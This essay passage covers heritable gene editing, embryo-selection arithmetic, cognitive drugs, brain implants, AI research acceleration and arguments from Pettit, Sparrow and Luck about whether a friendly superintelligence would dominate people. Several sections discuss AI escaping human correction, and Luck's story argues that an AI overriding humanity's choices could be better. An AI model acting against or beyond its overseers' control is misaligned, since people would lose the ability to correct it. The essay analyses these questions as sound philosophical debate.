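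Transhumanists point out that disgust has often misled people. Many once felt it at marriages between people of different races, and Kass himself opposed IVF in the early 1970s. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives a more sympathetic reply. It suggests that the sense of hubris people feel about improving on nature may reflect the practical truth that meddling with complicated living systems often backfires. If so, the feeling is a good reason to investigate a particular enhancement, and the evolutionary question is a way to do it.

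That reply assumes the feeling is about danger. Kass may mean that some acts are wrong even when they cause no harm. Bostrom and Ord say it is sometimes hard to tell whether he objects to the effects of enhancement or to the control people would exercise. If he objects to the control, no evidence about safety would answer him. But then he can't expect people who don't share the feeling to accept a ban because of it.

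### The calls for a moratorium

The recent campaign against heritable editing relies more on safety than on repugnance. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a worldwide ten-year moratorium. According to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), they consider the technique unsafe and think the world lacks the rules and ethical agreement to go ahead. They want stronger legal bans, no funding or academic credit for researchers who break them, and restricted access to the equipment. They support somatic editing, which many of their members develop.

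BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures. The three organisations repeated it that November, after news that companies wanted to commercialise the technique. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) asks for safety data from several generations of monkeys or other primates before anyone proceeds. Macaques seldom give birth before age four, so ten years would allow about two generations. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, made the case again in August, citing the lack of medical need as well as safety and ethics.

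As of November 2026, no country had a law explicitly permitting heritable editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). South Africa's research ethics council had withdrawn a section on it from its guidelines after scientists, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns, and a national meeting in October reached no decision.

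Wits University also describes an unsolved technical problem. An edit may reach some of an embryo's cells and miss others. If the missed cells grow into the liver, an edit against liver disease will fail. Scientists can test a few cells, but they would have to destroy the embryo to test them all.

Most couples at risk of passing on a serious single-gene disease can already avoid it by IVF with embryo testing. When both parents carry cystic fibrosis, for example, each embryo has a 75 per cent chance of being free of the disease. Editing would help only in the very rare cases where every embryo would be affected. More's principle requires decision makers to consider such alternatives, so even a proactionary regulator might accept a pause. The ten-year limit also resembles More's rule about revisiting decisions. For enhancement, embryo testing is a weaker alternative, because it can't supply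 a trait that none of the embryos has. But researchers don't yet know which combinations of genes to edit for intelligence or personality, so a pause now would deny little to people who want enhancement.

The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new molecular techniques could make heritable edits reversible, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). This would answer critics' common objection that such edits can't be undone, and so weaken the case for prohibition. Reversibility would help with harms that people notice in time, but would do nothing for a child who had already developed a disease because of the edit. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, who are more concerned with who enforces the rules, want binding international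 standards before heritable editing moves from research towards the clinic.

### When a mistake could affect everyone

Transhumanists largely agree with one another about the memory trial. They disagree sharply about whether to treat superintelligence in the same way.

More's 2005 text is about chemicals, crops and medicine and doesn't mention superintelligence, but he has since opposed pausing AI development. The proactionary argument against a pause is that about 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases linked to ageing, and advanced AI might help to cure those diseases. These deaths are certain, while an AI takeover is a hypothetical threat. People have also learned to make technologies safe mainly by using them. The proactionary principle includes "learning by acting", and engineers can't find the faults in a machine they aren't allowed to build. So those who want a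 pause should have to show that it would do more good than harm.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want people to be free to enhance themselves, but they distinguish harms a person can accept for themselves from irreversible harms to everyone. The twenty volunteers can read about the epilepsy and decide. Nobody can ask eight billion people whether they accept a risk of extinction, and those who refused couldn't opt out. Bostrom argued in his 2002 paper on existential risks that trial and error can't work for such risks because we would have no chance to learn from the error. Yudkowsky holds that a superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, and he wants an international halt.

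Suppose a technology has a 5 per cent chance of serious failure each time someone tries a new version. If people survive the failures and learn from them, ten attempts will produce a few accidents at most and a much safer technology. If a single failure would be final, and nothing learned along the way lowers the danger, the chance of getting through all ten attempts is about 60 per cent.

Enhancement could endanger people other than the enhanced, and the harm from some AI is limited. Yudkowsky thinks trial and error might work for human enhancement, though he doesn't expect it to work for AI. But he also fears that enhancement by trial and error could produce very powerful people who had gone mad, and everyone else would then suffer from a risk that only the enhanced had accepted. An AI that only reads X-rays, by contrast, can harm only a limited number of patients.

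Part of the disagreement is about whether to count future generations. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all deaths, so that a ten-year delay would mean 600 million deaths, or about 7 per cent of the people now alive. If only people now alive matter, and every life counts equally, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 7 percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept the delay for a far smaller reduction. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts them all, a reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. In a 2026 paper that considers only people now alive, he is much more willing to take the risk, and compares building superintelligence to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

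The two sides could settle that question and still disagree about AI, because they start from different factual assumptions. Proactionaries assume that failures will be small enough, and appear early enough, for people to notice and correct them. Yudkowsky assumes that a machine much more capable than its makers could stop them from correcting it, so people might not be able to recover from the first serious failure. So far, people have been able to correct the AI systems that misbehaved. That supports the proactionary assumption for machines that people can still control, but it is weak evidence about machines that could resist.

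It has become harder to set the issue aside by calling superhuman AI hypothetical. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) argues that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last, and that there is no compelling reason to expect progress to stop just short of the human level. This shows that superhuman AI may well arrive, but not that it would be hostile or impossible to correct.

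More's own principle leaves open whether to go ahead. It gives priority to irreversible harms, but also to immediate threats and more certain ones. If More came to believe that an uncorrectable failure was likely and close, these priorities would count in favour of restricting AI. Yudkowsky would lose his main reason for treating AI differently from the memory therapy if he came to believe that people could recover from such failures.

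## How far enhancement can raise human ability, compared with AI

Max More and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about AI, but both want people to become more intelligent. How much more intelligent people could become depends on the method. The gain from embryo selection is the easiest to estimate, because a short formula gives its expected value.

### The arithmetic of embryo selection

A couple's embryos differ because each inherits a different random half of each parent's genes. Suppose the parents have every embryo scored for intelligence and implant the one with the highest score. The expected gain is how much higher the child's IQ will be, on average, than if they had picked an embryo at random:

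expected gain = (expected best of *n*) × SD × √(R²/2)

Here *n* is the number of embryos. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people vary, and on IQ tests it is 15 points. The expected best of *n* is how far above the mean the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve falls on average, which is 0.56 SD for two draws and 1.54 SD for ten. R² is the share of the variance in IQ (the square of the SD) that the genetic score predicts across the population. The formula divides R² by two because the genetic variance among full siblings is only about half that among unrelated people.

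A couple might choose among ten embryos using a score that predicts IQ with an R² of 0.10. Predicted IQs would have an SD of 15 × √0.10, or 4.7 points, across the whole population, but only 15 × √0.05, or 3.4 points, among one couple's embryos. The highest-scoring of the ten would on average be 1.54 of these smaller SDs above their mean, so the expected gain from choosing it is about 5 IQ points.

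| Embryos to choose from | Score predicts 10% of variance | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |

Each extra embryo to choose from adds less to the gain. Going from 10 embryos to 100 increases it by only about 60 per cent, and few couples get ten healthy embryos from a round of IVF. Some implanted embryos will also fail to produce a baby, and the couple must then use their second choice.

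Carl Shulman and Bostrom made this kind of estimate well known in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that future scores would be good enough to give a couple's embryos a predicted spread of 7.5 points, which corresponds to the last column of the table. The independent writer Gwern extended their work with 2016 data in *Embryo selection*. Using the best score then available to select from ten embryos would have gained about 3 points, and Gwern put the upper limit for scores based on common genetic variants at about 9.

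### How accurate the scores are now

For choosing among a couple's embryos, the relevant R² is the one between siblings. A score can predict well among unrelated people partly because parents who carry favourable variants also tend to give their children more books and better schools. Embryos of the same couple would all grow up in the same home, so that part of the prediction doesn't help to choose among them. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* reports that scores predict up to 11 per cent of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people, and that these family-level effects are strongest for cognitive and educational traits.

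The most accurate published result comes from researchers at a company that sells such scores. They tested their score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The score's correlation with results on a short reasoning test was 0.41 among unrelated people and only slightly lower, 0.36, between siblings. The test has 13 questions, so luck affects the results. After the researchers corrected for that and added a smaller sample of American children, the sibling correlation was 0.45. This corresponds to an R² of 0.20, which in the formula gives a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos. Without the correction, the gain is just under 6.

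The correction is reasonable, since parents care about a child's ability, not her luck on a 13-question test, but it depends on a good estimate of how noisy the test is. A bigger reason for caution is that the company hasn't disclosed how it calculates the score, so outsiders can't check the headline accuracy. One of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper for that reason. The researchers also ran their analysis on a weaker score built from public data. The results support their finding that most of the score's predictive power remains when siblings are compared, but they don't confirm how accurate the company's own score is.

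The gain would also be smaller for many families. The researchers built the score from data on people of European descent, and its effect was about a third weaker among African Americans and about 40 per cent weaker among East Asian Americans, though the East Asian sample was very small. If the effect weakened as much between siblings, the gain would fall from 7 points to between 4 and 5.

Even 7 points is only an average. Siblings' IQs differ a good deal for reasons that current polygenic scores don't capture. If their IQs correlate at about 0.5, as in most studies, more than one in five of the selected children would still fall below the average for that couple's embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses the same kind of derivation to argue that selecting for a trait like IQ has limited value.

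The sibling data are also relevant to Savulescu's claim that parents have a reason to choose the more intelligent embryo. The sibling with the higher score tended to have more education, a higher-status job and a higher family income. The researchers found no link with general happiness or satisfaction at work, although the sample may have been too small to detect a weak one.

### Stimulants in healthy adults

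Adults who want to improve their minds today have few options besides drugs. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled placebo-controlled studies of people who were well rested and had no diagnosis. Across 24 studies of methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, a dose improved performance by 0.21 SD on average, enough to move someone in the middle of a group of 100 up about eight places. Its largest effects were on recall (0.43 SD) and sustained attention (0.42 SD). Across 14 studies of modafinil, which doctors prescribe for narcolepsy, the average improvement was 0.12 SD. Dexamphetamine showed no reliable benefit.

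Multiplying these figures by 15 would not give a valid estimate of IQ gains, because most of the tests measured something narrow, such as remembering a list of words, and the benefit lasts only as long as the drug does. Methylphenidate might help a student revise vocabulary without helping an engineer design a bridge.

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task. Forty healthy volunteers took methylphenidate, modafinil, dexamphetamine and a placebo in separate sessions, and neither they nor the staff knew which was which. In each session, the volunteers solved knapsack problems, which involve filling a bag with the most valuable set of items without going over a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms. One item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth £60, and two others weigh 5 kilograms and are worth £45 each. The first item has the highest value per kilogram,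 but packing it leaves no room for either of the others, so the total is £60 instead of £90. With a dozen items there are 4,096 possible combinations, so it helps to think before moving any of them.

On the drugs, the volunteers worked longer and moved more items. With methylphenidate, they took about 50% longer than with the placebo. But each move added less value, and their final bags were worth less on average, although their chance of finding the best combination didn't fall significantly. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug. The researchers concluded that the drugs raise motivation but make people search more randomly.

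The experiment was small, with forty people taking single doses, and it doesn't contradict the pooled studies, which mostly used simpler tasks. Together, the experiment and the pooled studies suggest that stimulants help healthy people keep at routine work but do little for difficult reasoning. The colleagues competing for a bonus might all end up taking a drug that makes them busier without improving how well they do their jobs.

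### Reading words from the brain

Brain–computer interfaces have improved much faster than drugs. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Electrodes in his brain record activity when he tries to speak, and software turns it into text. Over nearly two years he used the device at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, and he kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute. In tests with set sentences, the software got more than 99 per cent of the words right.

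The other speeds in this table come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of published trials.

| Way of producing words | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 |
| Speech BCI in everyday use at home | 56 |
| Fastest speech BCI in the review, limited to 1,024 words | 78 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 |

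Communicating at 56 words a minute is an enormous improvement for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person can already speak faster than that without surgery.

Larger trials are starting. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that Neuralink had more than 30 participants by November 2026. American regulators had just let it begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that companies use to seek approval for sale. Neuralink says this is the first pivotal trial of an implanted BCI in the United States. The Next Web's *Neuralink finally has a real rival* reports that Paradromics had put its first lasting implant into a patient but had not yet shown it working.

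Paradromics reports the highest data rate, more than 200 bits a second in animal tests (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026, *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*). The paper estimates about 10 bits a second for electrodes that rest on the brain's surface and about 1 for devices threaded through a blood vessel. Written English carries roughly one bit per letter, because readers can guess many letters from the ones before. At five letters to a word, the man with ALS was sending about 5 bits a second, and someone in conversation sends about 13.

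So the device can already transmit much more information than a person needs to express. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but act at only about 10 bits a second. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* says their paper criticizes BCI companies for overengineering, but argues for high data rates anyway. A richer signal should help software work out what someone means faster and with fewer mistakes. But the person still has to think of the sentence, and none of these trials tested whether an implant can improve thinking. A device that did so would probably have to send signals into the brain or do some of the thinking itself, which raises the separate question of merging with AI.

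### Forecasts of much larger gains

Some advocates expect far more from enhancement than the current evidence shows. Several discussed its prospects online in 2026, in response to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. A reader asked why the scenario left out brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which the reader thought might raise intelligence by 3 to 4 standard deviations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario, answered that he didn't expect BCIs to do that and would probably have written a different scenario if he did.

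An advocate of genetic enhancement agreed with him about BCIs but thought embryo methods were very likely to give a gain of 2 SD, and pretty likely to give 3 to 6 SD or more, within a single generation. Another participant withdrew an earlier, optimistic proposal for editing the genes of living adults, because they now thought it couldn't work without big breakthroughs in editing genes and delivering the editing machinery to cells. They thought enhancing adults looked much harder than changing embryos, which they expected to succeed within a couple of decades. These people follow the field closely, but none of their forecasts is based on a trial.

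A gain of 2 SD is 30 IQ points, about four times the gain expected from using the best published score to choose among ten embryos. At that accuracy, a couple would need roughly four billion embryos to gain 30 points in one round of selection, so the advocates have other techniques in mind. Editing could change hundreds of variants in one embryo. Shulman and Bostrom discussed turning stem cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combining them, and selecting again, which could fit several generations into a few years in a laboratory. They calculated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten might add up to 65 points. Biologists have bred mice from eggs made from stem cells, but the human version is still experimental.

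The formula also becomes less reliable as the gains get larger, because it adds up the effects of different variants as if they were independent. That seems roughly accurate within the range of people alive today. The advocate in the 2026 discussion said the main uncertainty was whether the effects would keep adding up, since someone who already had hundreds of favourable variants might gain little from the next hundred. Yudkowsky fears that a brain with many changes at once might not even work properly.

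If the optimists are right, the results would still be less superhuman than they sound. On a bell curve, about one person in a billion is 6 SD above average, so there should be about eight such people alive now. A child with average parents and a gain of 6 SD would be a match for them. So even the top of the forecast range falls short of radical enhancement, unless the parents were already exceptional. (No test can measure an IQ of 190 reliably, because there are far too few people to calibrate it on.)

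### Two decades for a child, months for a model

An embryo that parents select in December 2026 will be born in 2027 and turn 18 in 2045. If she becomes a scientist, she may publish her first important work around 2055. Better genetics can't shorten this timeline by much. A society that wanted a generation of enhanced adults by 2040 would have needed to begin several years ago, using polygenic scores much less accurate than today's.

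AI developers release better models every few months. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Models without that ability had improved by about 6 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. That is a gain of 24 points over GPT-5 in fifteen months, a rate well above the earlier trend, although they caution that this is only one model.

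Part of the reason may be that AI now does much of the work of improving AI. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic, where it saw internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

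METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, and outsiders can't examine those.

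I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open how long each round of improvement would take and whether the gains would hold up. METR's findings are some of the first direct evidence on both. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would require. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't contribute to the assessment. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

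1. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If overall progress has doubled and computing power hasn't sped up, better methods must be arriving about two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, multiplying the work by four only doubles the rate of discovery. A rate two to three times as high therefore needs four to nine times as much work.
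3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more help. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now makes each researcher about ten times as productive.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times, which is close to the calculated answer. In the second step, a small change in how much computing power matters would change that answer a lot. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The third step is also a reason to doubt the extrapolation, because progress slows if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

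Cotra's extrapolation would have to be wrong by a factor of about twenty for the enhanced child to reach adulthood before superintelligence arrives. That is quite possible, since extrapolations of this kind are often badly wrong, but even then she would only just be an adult. Adults can use drugs and implants straight away, but so far these offer healthy people very little.

### Speed, copying and size

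Even if AI progress stalled for fifty years, there would be physical reasons to expect machines to eventually surpass enhanced humans. Bostrom collects these reasons in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary computer chip performs about two billion steps in that time. Signals travel at around 120 metres a second along the fastest nerve fibres, and at a large fraction of the speed of light (300 million metres a second) through a computer's cables. Genes can affect how well a brain is wired, but no known enhancement would make neurons work even ten times faster.

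These speeds also limit size. For a signal to cross a brain and return within a hundredth of a second, the brain can be no more than about 60 centimetres wide. At the speed of light, the same limit would allow a machine about 1,500 kilometres across. Human brains are much smaller than 60 centimetres because they have to fit inside a skull and, at birth, through the mother's pelvis, whereas a company can make a computer bigger by adding another building.

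AI's most important advantage over enhanced humans may be that it can be copied. A hospital that needs a hundred surgeons has to train a hundred people for more than a decade each. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as it can buy chips and electricity for, and each copy starts with everything the original learned. If an enhanced scientist makes a discovery, others can read her paper, but nobody can copy her training and judgment into another person's brain.

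Critics can fairly object that fast components alone don't make a machine intelligent. The brain's components are slow, but it accomplishes a great deal because about 86 billion neurons work at the same time. It also runs on about 20 watts, much less than a single chip in a modern AI data centre uses. Vinge raised a related doubt in 1993, when he asked whether a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight. The physical argument shows that machines have a much higher ceiling than brains, but not that anyone knows how to build a machine that reaches it. The pace of recent progress is better evidence on that question.

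### Why IQ points and AI scores can't be compared

A score of 174 on the AI index is not an IQ, although the index and IQ tests happen to produce similar numbers. An IQ score describes how someone ranks among other people. A score of 115, for example, means doing better than about 84 per cent of them. If a drug raised everyone's ability equally and psychologists then updated the tests, the average IQ would still be 100.

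Epoch AI chose the index's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It places every other model by how it does on the same tests. If Epoch AI had set those two models at 100 and 200 instead, the best score would have been rising by 70 points a year, with no change in the models. Nobody can convert the actual rise of 14 points a year into IQ points.

Giving a model an IQ test wouldn't solve the problem. IQ tests are useful because people who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on others, including kinds that aren't on the test. That pattern may not hold for a machine. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but can't read a sentence, and a model can be excellent at proofs but unreliable at planning a week's work. The test questions may also have been in the model's training data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)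 write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even comparing new models with one another is becoming difficult.

People and machines can still be compared on particular tasks by giving both the same problem and the same amount of time. Chess is the clearest case because players and programs can play each other. An enhancement that made an average player as good as the world champion would be the largest gain anyone has achieved, but that player would still lose to a free chess program on a phone.

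## Would a benevolent superintelligence dominate enhanced humans?

If superintelligence threatens people's freedom, it does so through its power over them, and greater skill alone doesn't give it that power. A chess player who always loses to the program on her phone is as free as before, because the program can't stop her from moving house, changing jobs or altering her body. Sparrow calls the threat domination, a term from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit has done more than anyone to revive *republicanism*, a tradition of thought about freedom that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American political party.

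### The slave of a kind master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces "domination" to the Latin *dominus*, a master. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit holds that one person dominates another to the extent that three things are true:

1. The first person has the capacity to interfere with the second.
2. They can interfere on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect choices that are open to the second person.

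In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts it as interference to remove an option, replace it with a worse one (usually by attaching a penalty), mislead someone about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. He uses "arbitrary" to mean unchecked, so a power can be arbitrary even if its holder always uses it well.

The usual example of domination is a slave with a kind master. Suppose the master lets his slave marry, travel and earn money, and never interferes in forty years. The master could still withdraw any of these permissions tomorrow, and the slave could do nothing about it. Domination is therefore different from being less able, being harmed or being interfered with.

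| Case | Lower ability | Harm | Interference | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner playing a chess champion | Yes | No | No | No |
| A farmer whose barn burns down after a lightning strike | No | Yes | No | No |
| A drinker whose friend keeps the key to his drinks cabinet, on his instructions | No | No | Yes | No |
| A clever slave whose kind master leaves him alone | No | No | No | Yes |

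Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, retells Pettit's example of the drinks cabinet. A drinker gives a friend the key and asks her to return it only after 24 hours' notice. When she makes him wait, she interferes with his choice on terms that he set. If she kept the key because she had decided for herself that he drank too much, she would dominate him, however good her reasons. Pettit thinks the laws of a well-run democracy can resemble the first arrangement, because citizens control the state that restricts them.

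Some powers over other people are too slight to matter, and Pettit is mainly concerned with those that affect *basic liberties*, such as speaking one's mind, moving house and managing one's own affairs. He wants everyone to have enough protection in these to pass the *eyeball test*. People pass if they can look others in the eye without having good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. A slave who completely trusts his kind master still fails, because the master's power gives him good reason for fear or deference whether or not he feels any. A shy person with full legal protection passes despite his shyness.

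### From posthumans to machines

Agar had a similar worry about enhanced humans. According to Hughes, he expected radically enhanced people to see their interests as separate from everyone else's. He thought their abilities would threaten ordinary people's autonomy even if the enhanced people meant well, because ordinary people would still be living under the rule of a power they couldn't understand.

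Hughes disagreed with Agar for fifteen years and still does about posthumans, but in October 2026 he wrote that Agar had described a real danger and aimed the argument at the wrong target. Hughes argues that enhanced people will arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate and fund. He says superintelligent machines are arriving all at once, serve their makers' profits and are opaque even to those makers. He concludes that Agar's case is strong against machine minds but weak against gradual, democratic enhancement.

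Pettit's conditions support Hughes about a single enhanced neighbour, because however clever she is, the police can arrest her and the voters outnumber her. The conditions would not support him if ten thousand enhanced people ran the army and the courts, even if those people had arrived one at a time. In his letter to the philosopher John Danaher, Agar points out that people should try to prevent dementia whether it comes on suddenly or slowly. Gradual change helps only if everyone else uses the time to make rules.

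Hughes partly accepts this, because he says billionaires are already dangerous posthumans. Their wealth buys them surveillance, political power and control over information. This stretches the word "posthuman", since billionaires have ordinary human bodies and brains. But it fits Pettit's theory well, because money can give someone unchecked power over others just as a better brain can.

Hughes proposes what he calls "a conservative immigration policy" for machines. A democratic state would decide whether and how to allow machines with wills of their own. It would then examine their values and behaviour, and extend their legal status as they earned its trust. Hughes thinks machines could eventually become legal persons, but he doesn't want anyone to assume this from the start, because their minds could differ from ours far more than any mammal's does. A cognitively enhanced elephant, he thinks,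 would be more likely to fit into human society. He knows the comparison with immigration is ironic, since he favours open borders for people, but he says we already know what people are like.

This is a sensible policy for granting rights, but a machine doesn't need rights to dominate anyone. It could run a country's banks and power stations without being a citizen. A powerful machine could also ignore the policy, just as a traveller could walk past an immigration officer who had no way to stop them. The policy would therefore have to start before the machines became powerful, and limit what they controlled as well as their legal status.

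### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow applies Pettit's theory directly to superintelligence. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, puts his argument into numbered steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. If they should want nothing to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

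The third step relies on the claim that even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices. If that is true, it could also interfere with their morphological freedom. It might let everyone modify themselves as they pleased, but, like the slave who was allowed to travel, they would be doing so only with permission.

Luck uses a flight to explain why this argument matters so much. People board planes despite the risk of a fatal crash because they will very probably arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, people would refuse to board without needing to know the odds. If life under a kind superintelligence is bad, then even success in making AI friendly would be like the hijacking. The comparison assumes that staying at home is no worse than the hijacking, which may not be true for someone dying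 of a disease that the machine could cure.

The first objection is that a friendly superintelligence would interfere only for people's own good. Sparrow answers that a dictator who acts only in his subjects' interests is still a dictator. People under another's power are free only if they can contest and resist its use. Suppose a superintelligence predicts that Nadia, the barrister, would regret taking a job abroad, and deletes the offer before she sees it. It may be right about the regret, but the decision was hers to make. Even if it approves of the job and leaves the offer alone, she still depends on its approval.

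Sparrow argues that a superintelligence could still dominate people if it asked what they wanted and then carried out their wishes. He sees some merit in the opposite view, since people can use AI as a tool for their own purposes. But he says that power must be "hostage to reason", which means that those who hold it must justify their plans and can't go ahead if they fail to convince people. Citizens can, as a last resort, overthrow a government that ignores them, whereas a superintelligence that dropped a plan after losing a referendum would be respecting the result only because it chose to.

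This answer assumes that people could not stop the machine. Sparrow calls that assumption "an article of faith" among writers on superintelligence, and he adopts it from them without much argument. His conclusion therefore applies to a machine that has escaped human control or could do so at will, not to every machine that is more intelligent than people.

The third objection is that designers could build a machine that would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that the machine would still dominate people if it could harm them should it ever want to. People would be free only if the machine were *unable* to act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and he wonders whether a machine with such limits would be a genuine agent.

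Luck answers the doubt about agency well. Most people cannot want to torture a child for fun, but nobody thinks this makes them less of an agent. Simpson reports that, for Pettit, a limit inside someone's mind can prevent domination if it disables them as a phobia does. A man whose fear of heights keeps him off a roof terrace has no power to push anyone over its edge. On Pettit's theory, then, a machine with an equally disabling inability to harm people would in principle not dominate them.

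Sparrow's better reply is that making the machine's motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests. Designers could avoid this by leaving a way to change those motives. But then whoever could change them would have the machine's power over everyone else, and that person or company would need a check too.

Sparrow thinks people would also fail the eyeball test. They would have good reason to please the machine in case it turned against them, much as dogs and cats try to please their owners, and he expects some to live in fear. Even if a superintelligence were so kind or persuasive that nobody feared it, people would still fail the test, as the trusting slave does.

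Even so, Sparrow allows that perhaps people should agree to become AI's pets if the benefits were spectacular and they recognised what they were giving up. His argument is therefore a strong reason against building a superintelligence, but other reasons could outweigh it.

### God and the optimal amount of freedom

Luck objects that Sparrow's reasoning would also count against God. The philosopher Richard Swinburne describes God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being knows which action is best, and no irrational influence can keep it from acting on that knowledge, so Swinburne concludes that it must be perfectly good. But people couldn't overthrow God, could hardly look God in the eye as an equal, and would be consulted only if God chose to consult them. By Sparrow's standard, God would dominate everyone, so even believers should wish that God didn't exist.

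Some people will accept that conclusion, but it is a problem for those who would be glad to learn that a perfectly good God exists, because they seem to think that being dominated can be acceptable. People do have good reason to be more cautious about AI than about God, since Swinburne's God is good by definition and engineers who try to build a friendly superintelligence may fail. But this difference doesn't help Sparrow much, because he claims that even a truly friendly superintelligence would be bad for people's freedom.

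Luck rejects the first step of the argument, holding that people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate them for the right reasons. Luck calls this *optimal* rather than maximal freedom, and supports the view with a story about technologically transformed humans.

In the story, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and uses it to develop technologies that change people forever. Despite the machine's efforts, the technologies make extreme decadence possible, and people's desires slowly become corrupt. To protect their luxury, people decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. The story has two possible endings, and which one happens depends on luck. In the first, the machine can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against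 those interests and stops the attack. The second ending is plainly better, even though it is the only one in which the machine dominates people.

The story does show that freedom from domination isn't the only thing that matters, but it's less clear that a republican has to give anything up. Pettit's basic liberties are choices that everyone can exercise at the same time, so nobody has a basic liberty to wipe out other civilisations. Every decent legal system stops people from killing their neighbours. But a machine able to stop all of humanity from going to war could probably stop people from doing almost anything else.

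Luck also compares only two machines. A third might have the power only to block attacks on other civilisations. It couldn't take orders from the corrupted humans, because they would switch it off, but their ancestors could have authorised it in advance, as the drinker did when he gave away his key, and written its limits into a constitution that takes decades to amend. Such a machine would be very hard to build, and one strong enough to prevent a war might not stay within its limits. But if it worked, it would prevent the massacre without giving the machine power over the whole of people's lives.

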